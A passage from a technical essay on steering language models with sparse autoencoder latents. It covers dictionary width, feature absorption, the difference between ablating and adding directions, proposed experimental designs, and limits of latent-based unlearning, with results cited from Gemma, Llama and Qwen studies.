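The method pushes the activation away from $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is roughly the average activation. The dictionary affects steering only through $b_{\text{dec}}$ and the reconstruction error, not through which individual latents it contains. Two dictionaries of very different widths would therefore steer almost identically if both reconstructed the activation well.

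The experiments fit this account. Using SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on images like those in the test, Chatzoudis and colleagues raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP on the CIFAR-100 image set from 64.0 to 68.1 per cent, and that of another version on photographs of birds from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent. When they used one SAE trained on three image sets together, its reconstructions of the bird photographs were worse than predicting the average activation, and accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent.

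A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately at the same L0, so it could improve the results of amplifying all the active latents without providing any finer concepts. Testing width this way therefore measures reconstruction more than precision. A test of precision has to steer with latents chosen for a concept.

### What a decisive test would need

A better test would compare dictionaries on the same concepts, and compare their side effects when each has moved the concept equally far. It could run as follows:

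1. Choose the concepts before looking at any dictionary. Include broad ones, such as sport, and narrow ones within them, such as baseball.
2. Train SAEs of several widths on the same layer and text, each at several values of L0 and from several random starts.
3. Search every dictionary in the same way, using the same examples and trying the same number of candidate latents for each concept. Keep the best single latent and the best sum of, say, up to ten.
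4. On new prompts, increase the push in small steps until the concept reaches a fixed score that depends on how much of it appears. For sport, this means counting different sports.
5. Record the push relative to the length of the activations, and measure side effects at that push.

Using several random starts matters because SAEs of the same width can differ greatly. In the Pythia experiments, unpenalised SAEs trained from different random starts shared fewer than 2 per cent of their latents, on a strict test that required both encoder and decoder directions to match. With one SAE per width, a researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of width. Testing several values of L0 matters because the letter experiments showed that an L0 limit suited to a narrow dictionary can cause heavy absorption in a wide one.

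Giving each dictionary the same number of search attempts keeps the wider one from scoring higher only because it gets more tries. A second version of the experiment could let the search grow with the dictionary and report how long it takes. This would show whether a wide dictionary has better latents that a user with limited time would be unlikely to find.

Comparing side effects at equal strength can make the less precise latent look better. Suppose a push of 4 along a latent from a narrow dictionary makes sport appear in 20 per cent more texts and causes errors in 3 per cent of unrelated answers. For the same push along a latent from a wide dictionary, the figures are 10 and 2 per cent. If both effects grow in proportion to the push, the wide dictionary's latent needs a push of 8 to match the other's effect on sport, and it then causes errors in 4 per cent of unrelated answers, more than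 the narrow dictionary's 3 per cent.

Dividing side effects by the size of the main effect, as Duan does, doesn't fully solve this problem. When Duan doubled the push on a group of GPT-2 latents from 0.5 to 1, their collateral per unit of effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71. A fixed threshold causes this kind of jump because a small push leaves many changes just below it, uncounted. The denominator, the total change in next-token scores, also includes changes to irrelevant tokens, so a latent that changes many of them may look cleaner than it is.

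Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use a procedure that avoids dividing. They steered four chat models to resist prompts designed to get around their safety training, and measured how much general knowledge, instruction following and fluency declined. For each limit on how far any of the three scores could fall, they chose the number of latents and the strength that gave the greatest safety. This shows the best available trade-off instead of comparing methods at one arbitrary strength. They compared SAE steering with adding a difference between average activations, and the SAE method preserved general performance better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The same procedure could compare dictionaries of different widths, although they did not design their study to do so.

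The scale for side effects should also stay the same when the dictionary changes. Researchers could use one later-layer SAE for every comparison, or avoid SAEs altogether by comparing the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are its next-token probabilities without and with steering, the average divergence is

$$K = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\Vert\, q_i)$$

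which is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. Duan records this quantity as well, but on a mixture of contexts that includes those where the latent fires most strongly, so it doesn't separate wanted from unwanted changes. On prompts that have nothing to do with the concept, nearly all of the divergence would be unwanted. A latent that never reaches the target should count as a failure for its dictionary instead of dropping out of the average.

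The experiment would also have to be larger than existing ones. With independent samples, reliably detecting an increase in misses from 12 to 20 per cent takes about 330 latents per width, more than three times as many as the refusal study tested in each Gemma dictionary. Using the same concepts at every width would reduce this number, because it removes the variation that comes from some concepts being harder to steer towards in any dictionary.

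The results would distinguish between the four views of width. If advocates are right, side effects for narrow concepts such as baseball should fall as the dictionary grows. If sceptics are right, the best single latent for sport should cover fewer sports or need a larger push. If summing several latents removes that disadvantage, the main problem would be selection. If the case for structure is right, broad latents in Matryoshka SAEs trained at the same widths should keep steering well as width increases, while those in ordinary SAEs get worse.

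## Does absorption damage adding a concept, or only removing it?

Absorption should do more harm when a user removes a concept than when a user adds one. It mainly changes when a latent fires, which affects ablation, whereas additive steering uses only the latent's decoder direction. If adding the best latent for sport steers worse in a wider dictionary, absorption may therefore not be the cause.

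### What each operation does to an absorbed concept

Let $p$ be the direction of a parent concept and $c$ the direction of its child, both of length one and at right angles. Under full absorption, the parent latent fires only when the child is absent, and the child latent supplies both concepts. If the dictionary keeps every decoder direction at length one, the two directions are

$$d_{\text{parent}} = p, \qquad d_{\text{child}} = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

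On the activation $p + c$, the child latent has the value $\sqrt{2}$, so it contributes exactly $p + c$. In the toy model from the case against width, the parent is present 25 per cent of the time and the child 5 per cent, so the child accompanies the parent in a fifth of its cases. The activation after each operation is:

| Operation | Neither concept present | Parent alone | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|---|
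| No steering | $0$ | $p$ | $p + c$ |
| Add 2 units of the parent's direction | $2p$ | $3p$ | $3p + c$ |
| Add 2 units of the child's direction | $1.41p + 1.41c$ | $2.41p + 1.41c$ | $2.41p + 2.41c$ |
| Clamp the parent latent to 2 | $2p$ | $2p$ | $3p + c$ |
| Ablate the parent latent | $0$ | $0$ | $p + c$ |
| Ablate the child latent | $0$ | $p$ | $0$ |
| Subtract 1 unit of the parent's direction | $-p$ | $0$ | $c$ |
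| Clamp the parent latent to −1 | $-p$ | $-p$ | $c$ |

Adding the parent's direction has the same effect on every token and promotes only the parent. Adding the child's direction also promotes the parent, by 0.71 units for each unit added.

Ablating the parent latent does nothing in the fifth of parent cases where the child is present. Ablating the child latent removes the parent concept as well as the child. Clamping the parent latent to a positive value overshoots by one unit wherever the child is present, but this matters less as the clamp gets stronger.

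Subtracting the parent's direction reaches the tokens that ablation misses, but it also pushes unrelated tokens to $-p$, which may be quite different from the mere absence of the parent. A better option in this model is to measure how much of the parent's direction each activation contains and subtract that amount:

$$x' = x - (p^{\top} x)\, p$$

This removes the parent everywhere and leaves the child intact. It needs only the parent latent's decoder direction, so the gaps in the latent's firing don't matter. In a real model, it would also remove part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with $p$. Its effectiveness would also depend on how closely the decoder direction matches the concept.

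The 0.71 comes from assuming that the child latent supplies equal amounts of the two concepts. If it supplies $r$ units of the child for each unit of the parent, then

$$d_{\text{child}} = \frac{p + r\,c}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}, \qquad p^{\top} d_{\text{child}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied has a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 8. Adding one unit of the latent's direction therefore adds only 0.12 units of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the latent on the word "short" still removes the "starts with S" feature, because the latent fires strongly enough there to supply all of it. A large $r$ makes the side effect of adding the child latent much smaller but doesn't reduce the side effect of ablating it.

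This holds when the user fixes the length of the added vector. Many researchers instead set it as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation. The "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent does on other words. If their maximums differ by the same factor, steering with each at twice its maximum would add about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Absorption could also harm adding indirectly, by making the right latent harder to find. In the toy model, the parent latent fires on 80 per cent of the instances of its concept and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.89, so a user who selects latents by how well they detect a concept would probably still find it. In the wide, sparse dictionary Zhang and colleagues used to study letters, the average letter latent had an F1 of 0.39. A user could easily reject such a latent even if its direction steers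 well.

### When the extra concept is a fault

Whether it matters that a child latent also promotes its parent depends on the two concepts. Someone who steers towards dogs will usually be happy to get "animal" as well, since a text about a dog is a text about an animal. Absorption may even help here, because $p + c$ is a combination that later layers have processed before. Adding $c$ alone to a text about furniture would give them a dog without an animal, which the model never represents in ordinary text.

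A user with both latents could test this, because the child's own direction is easy to recover in the toy model:

$$\sqrt{2}\; d_{\text{child}} - d_{\text{parent}} = c$$

If steering with this difference produced text about dogs as reliably as steering with the child latent, the absorbed parent would be unnecessary. If the text were odd or weaker, the parent would be useful for steering.

The word "short" always starts with S, so the algebra is the same, but someone steering towards short things doesn't need the spelling information. Additive steering usually changes every token, so it would also add information about the letter S to words such as "long". Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma-2-2B uses the S component of the "short" latent when a prompt asks for the word's first letter, so adding that component to other words could cause spelling mistakes, though later layers may hardly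 use it in ordinary prose. They did not add the latent's direction to other text, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

Other absorbed concepts apply to only some instances of the latent's own concept. For example, steering with the "st" latent that Zhang and colleagues found would also promote an initial S, even though "st" often comes in the middle of a word. This is a clearer fault than promoting "animal" along with "dog", because the extra concept doesn't follow from the one the user chose.

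Whether absorption is a problem for removal also depends on the aim. If a dog latent has absorbed "animal", ablating it removes both concepts. This suits someone who wants no animals in the text, but not someone who wants the model to write about a cat instead, because that still requires the concept "animal".

### Ablation can fail where steering works

Ablating a latent does nothing on tokens where it is already inactive, so the effect of ablation depends on how often the latent is inactive on its own concept. In the wide, sparse dictionary from Zhang and colleagues' study, ablating a typical letter latent would leave roughly three quarters of its letter's tokens unchanged, though absorption is responsible for only some of these.

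Chanin and colleagues' letter-swapping experiment could test how absorption affects removing and adding separately if someone sorted the words by whether the old letter's latent had fired. Removing the old letter should fail mainly on words where its latent had not fired, while adding the new letter should work about equally well on both groups.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, observed a gap between ablation and steering in a very different setting. They studied how Gemma-3-4B represents who is speaking: its usual assistant, an assigned character such as a janitor or a talking dog, or a character in a story. They used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 65 thousand latents at three layers. For each latent that passed their filters, they added or subtracted its direction at every token, scaled to twice the latent's highest recorded value. They generated 72 steered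 texts per latent from 12 prompts.

Latents 4360 and 133 at layer 9 fire in nearly all the requested stories and for most of the characters, but rarely in ordinary assistant replies. Adding either direction makes the writing more literary. Subtracting either one brings back the assistant's voice, as if the assistant were describing a character instead of playing one, and subtracting both has the strongest effect.

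Ablation was much less effective. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They give no counts, so it is hard to tell how general this was. One possible reason they give is that other latents represent the same thing, because the concept has split or the dictionary is redundant. Another is that the model recovers the information from another token.

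*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives direct evidence of overlap between latents in a dictionary of 32 thousand latents for layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Five latents had descriptions that mention coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each description and expected each latent to respond most to its own list, but most of the latents also fired on terms chosen for the others. Ablating one would therefore leave others active on many of the same words. In absorption, by contrast, the general latent is silent and a more specific one fires in its place.

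The difference in size between the two interventions could also explain much of the gap. Latent 4360 fires on only 1 to 3 per cent of tokens. Ablating it would remove at most its highest value on those tokens, while the steering experiment added or subtracted twice that value on every token. Averaged over a text, the change from steering is more than 60 times as large. For latent 133, which fires on 21 to 43 per cent of tokens, it is at least four times as large. Steering could therefore easily succeed where ablation fails, even if each latent were the only one for its concept.

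At this strength, steering may also exaggerate what a latent does. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions per layer, scaled like the latents' directions. The effect was consistent enough to pass their test for 72 per cent of the random directions at layer 9, 60 per cent at layer 17 and 40 per cent at layer 22. Most of these effects were hard to characterise, and none made a character behave like the assistant, so the more specific results probably reflect the latents. Still, a strong push can change the text consistently along a direction the model doesn't normally use for that purpose.

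At least five explanations can therefore account for a failed ablation, and they predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | What happens on a token where ablation fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The general latent is silent, and a latent for something more specific supplies its direction | Ablate the specific latent, then repeat after taking the general direction out of it |
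| Splitting | The latent is silent, and another recognisable piece of the concept fires | Ablate all the pieces |
| Redundancy | Several latents for the concept fire together | Ablate them one at a time and then together |
| Recovery from other tokens | The latent fires, but the model gets the information elsewhere | Ablate the concept at every token that contains it |
| Small intervention | The latent fires, but its value is low | Subtract a larger amount of its direction |

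Chanin and colleagues ran the absorption test on "short" and confirmed absorption. Danilov and colleagues did not report tests that would distinguish between the explanations for their own latents, and a gap in firing isn't enough to establish absorption. For example, latent 133 fires in 97.5 to 100 per cent of samples for three of the four assigned characters but in only 45 per cent for Jane, an English teacher. Another latent might have absorbed part of its concept for Jane, but Danilov and colleagues think the model plays her in a style closer to its usual assistant style, in which case there would be less for the latent to represent.

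### Suppressing three related latents together

If several latents represent a concept, suppressing them together should work better than suppressing one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested this with three latents from a dictionary of 32 thousand latents for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. Based on the texts where each latent fires most, the researchers had labelled them philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. All three are common in the model's answers to questions such as what fascinates it.

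The researchers suppressed the latents by subtracting their decoder directions at every token. They tested this on three reflective questions and three practical requests: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre. The experiment shows how well subtraction removes a concept and what else it damages, but it can't show whether ablation fails on absorbed cases, because subtraction doesn't use the encoder.

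Subtracting 1,000 units of one latent, the philosophy direction, reduced the share of reflective answers containing the counted vocabulary from 93 to 9 per cent. Subtracting 500 units of all three directions reduced the share from 75 per cent to zero, but on a narrower list of words. By this measure, using three latents gained little over using one.

The damage was greater on the practical requests. When the researchers subtracted 500 units of one direction, the recipe and the other practical texts stayed intact. With two directions, most recipes and tyre instructions remained readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation. With three, all the practical tasks broke down. Some recipes kept their usual layout but contained meaningless codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

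Subtracting three directions at once is also a larger push, so the researchers compared it with other pushes of about the same overall size. They counted texts with such placeholders, texts that an automatic check flagged as broken (mainly for repeating words or characters), and the variety of words relative to unsteered text:

| Directions subtracted | Texts | With placeholders | Flagged as broken | Variety of words |
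|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three related latents, 500 units each | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy latent alone, 1,000 units | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, 1,000 units, one at a time | 2,400 | 6 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three unrelated latents, 500 units each | 360 | 0 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The three related latents cause an unusual kind of damage, but all five unrelated sets produced more texts flagged as broken. The comparison with a single latent is less certain than the ninefold difference suggests, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and six of the seven placeholder texts came from the recipe and tyre prompts, which had only 12 texts each.

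Results from other models support only part of the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three related latents broke 20.8 per cent of practical texts, and subtracting one with a push of about the same overall size broke 12.5 per cent. That difference could be due to chance. Pushes of that size in random directions broke none. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 400 units of each of three latents broke 44.4 per cent, and subtracting 400 units of one latent broke none. The joint push was about 1.7 times as large, which may explain some of the difference.

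The researchers' explanation is that each latent supplies some of the content the model needs, and that the model falls back on the others when one is suppressed. Absorption offers another. If all three latents had absorbed some general concept that recipes also need, subtracting them together would remove it three times over. In its simplest form this doesn't fit, because two child latents that had each absorbed the same parent in equal proportion would have a similarity of

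$$\frac{(p + c_1)^{\top}(p + c_2)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and the actual similarities are −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Weaker sharing is harder to exclude. If each latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the parent, as in the case of "short", the shared part would raise the similarity between any two of them by just 0.014. The joint push would then remove 180 units of the parent, compared with 120 for the single latent at 1,000 units.

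Adding the three directions together also had a larger effect than adding one. It brought philosophical vocabulary into 89 per cent of the practical texts, compared with 56 per cent for one latent at about the same overall strength. Both made the text very repetitive, with less than 40 per cent of the normal variety of words. Absorption should matter mainly for removal, so the advantage of joint steering in both adding and removing the topic is little evidence of absorption. Several latents that each carry part of a topic could produce the same result.

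### A tennis latent that brings up soccer

Adding a child latent that has absorbed its parent should promote the parent too. A latent for tennis might then bring up other sports. Ronge and colleagues report an example from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the only latent there described as being about tennis. They gave the model the beginning "My favorite sport is" and steered at two strengths:

| Steering coefficient | How the model continued |
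|---|---|
| 0 | Baseball throughout |
| 1 | Soccer, then basketball, with no mention of tennis |
| 2 | Tennis, Serena Williams and Roger Federer, then golf, swimming, skiing, football and basketball |

An absorbed sport direction would loosely fit this result, but it doesn't explain why the model switched from baseball to soccer. The prompt is already about sport, and a push towards sport in general should favour baseball as much as soccer. The latent may instead respond to something that tennis and soccer share, such as international competition. The model may also have been close to choosing soccer anyway. Ronge and colleagues show one continuation at each steering strength, with a fixed random seed, and almost any small push can change which word the model picks. They don't settle on a cause, but suggest that the latent's description may be inadequate or that steering can take unexpected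 detours.

Their other examples make absorption look like a less likely general explanation. Steering with a latent for the effects of coffee on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8, it named hot tea first and then coffee. The related concept, tea, therefore appeared at the higher strengths, whereas in the tennis example the related concept appeared at the lower one. An absorbed parent makes up the same proportion of the direction at every strength, so it can't explain this reversal unless the model's response to steering is strongly non-linear.

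A latent described as "references to pigeons and airborne topics" comes closer to the expected pattern. When asked for an example of a bird, the model named the hummingbird without steering and the American robin at steering coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. It never named the pigeon. The latent may promote birds in general more than pigeons. But its description already covers more than pigeons, so the example may show only that the label was misleading.

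A better test would steer with the tennis latent many times on each of several prompts unrelated to sport, and count which sports appear. If the latent has absorbed "sport", other sports should appear more often than when steering with random vectors of the same size. Removing the general sport direction from the latent should then reduce mentions of other sports but not of tennis. This second step is needed because tennis and other sports occur together in ordinary text, so the model may go from tennis to other sports even if the latent contains only tennis.

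### Unlearning through latents

Unlearning aims to make a model lose its knowledge of a topic, for example to prevent misuse. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so at best it hides the knowledge while the steering is applied. Even hiding it requires covering the whole topic, so the gaps caused by absorption are more serious for unlearning than for most other uses.

Ablating only the general latent leaves the concept in place wherever a specific latent has absorbed it, but ablating the specific latents too also removes the specific concepts those latents represent. This damage could be large in a wide dictionary, because removing a single first-letter concept would mean ablating dozens of absorbing latents, which also fire on many tokens that start with other letters. Keeping general latents intact should avoid much of the damage, which is consistent with the better results of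 Matryoshka SAEs in the concept-removal tests.

Subtracting a direction avoids the gaps in firing, but it removes only what that direction represents. Ronge and colleagues subtracted a latent that was described as "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff". They did this while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model stopped writing "coffin" but used words such as "casket" instead, so the subtraction had suppressed the word without removing the concept. Counting only the occurrences of "coffin" in the output would have made the removal look like a complete success.

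Researchers testing unlearning should therefore ask about the topic in several ways, including paraphrases, other languages and questions whose answers avoid its usual vocabulary. To measure absorption's role, they could compare four interventions: ablating the general latent, ablating it with its absorbing latents, subtracting a fixed amount of its direction, and removing that direction's measured component from each activation. If absorption is the main obstacle, removing the measured component should work in the cases where ablating the general latent fails, and should damage other topics less than ablating the general and absorbing latents together. If removing the component leaves the same knowledge behind, the model probably also represents the topic along other directions.
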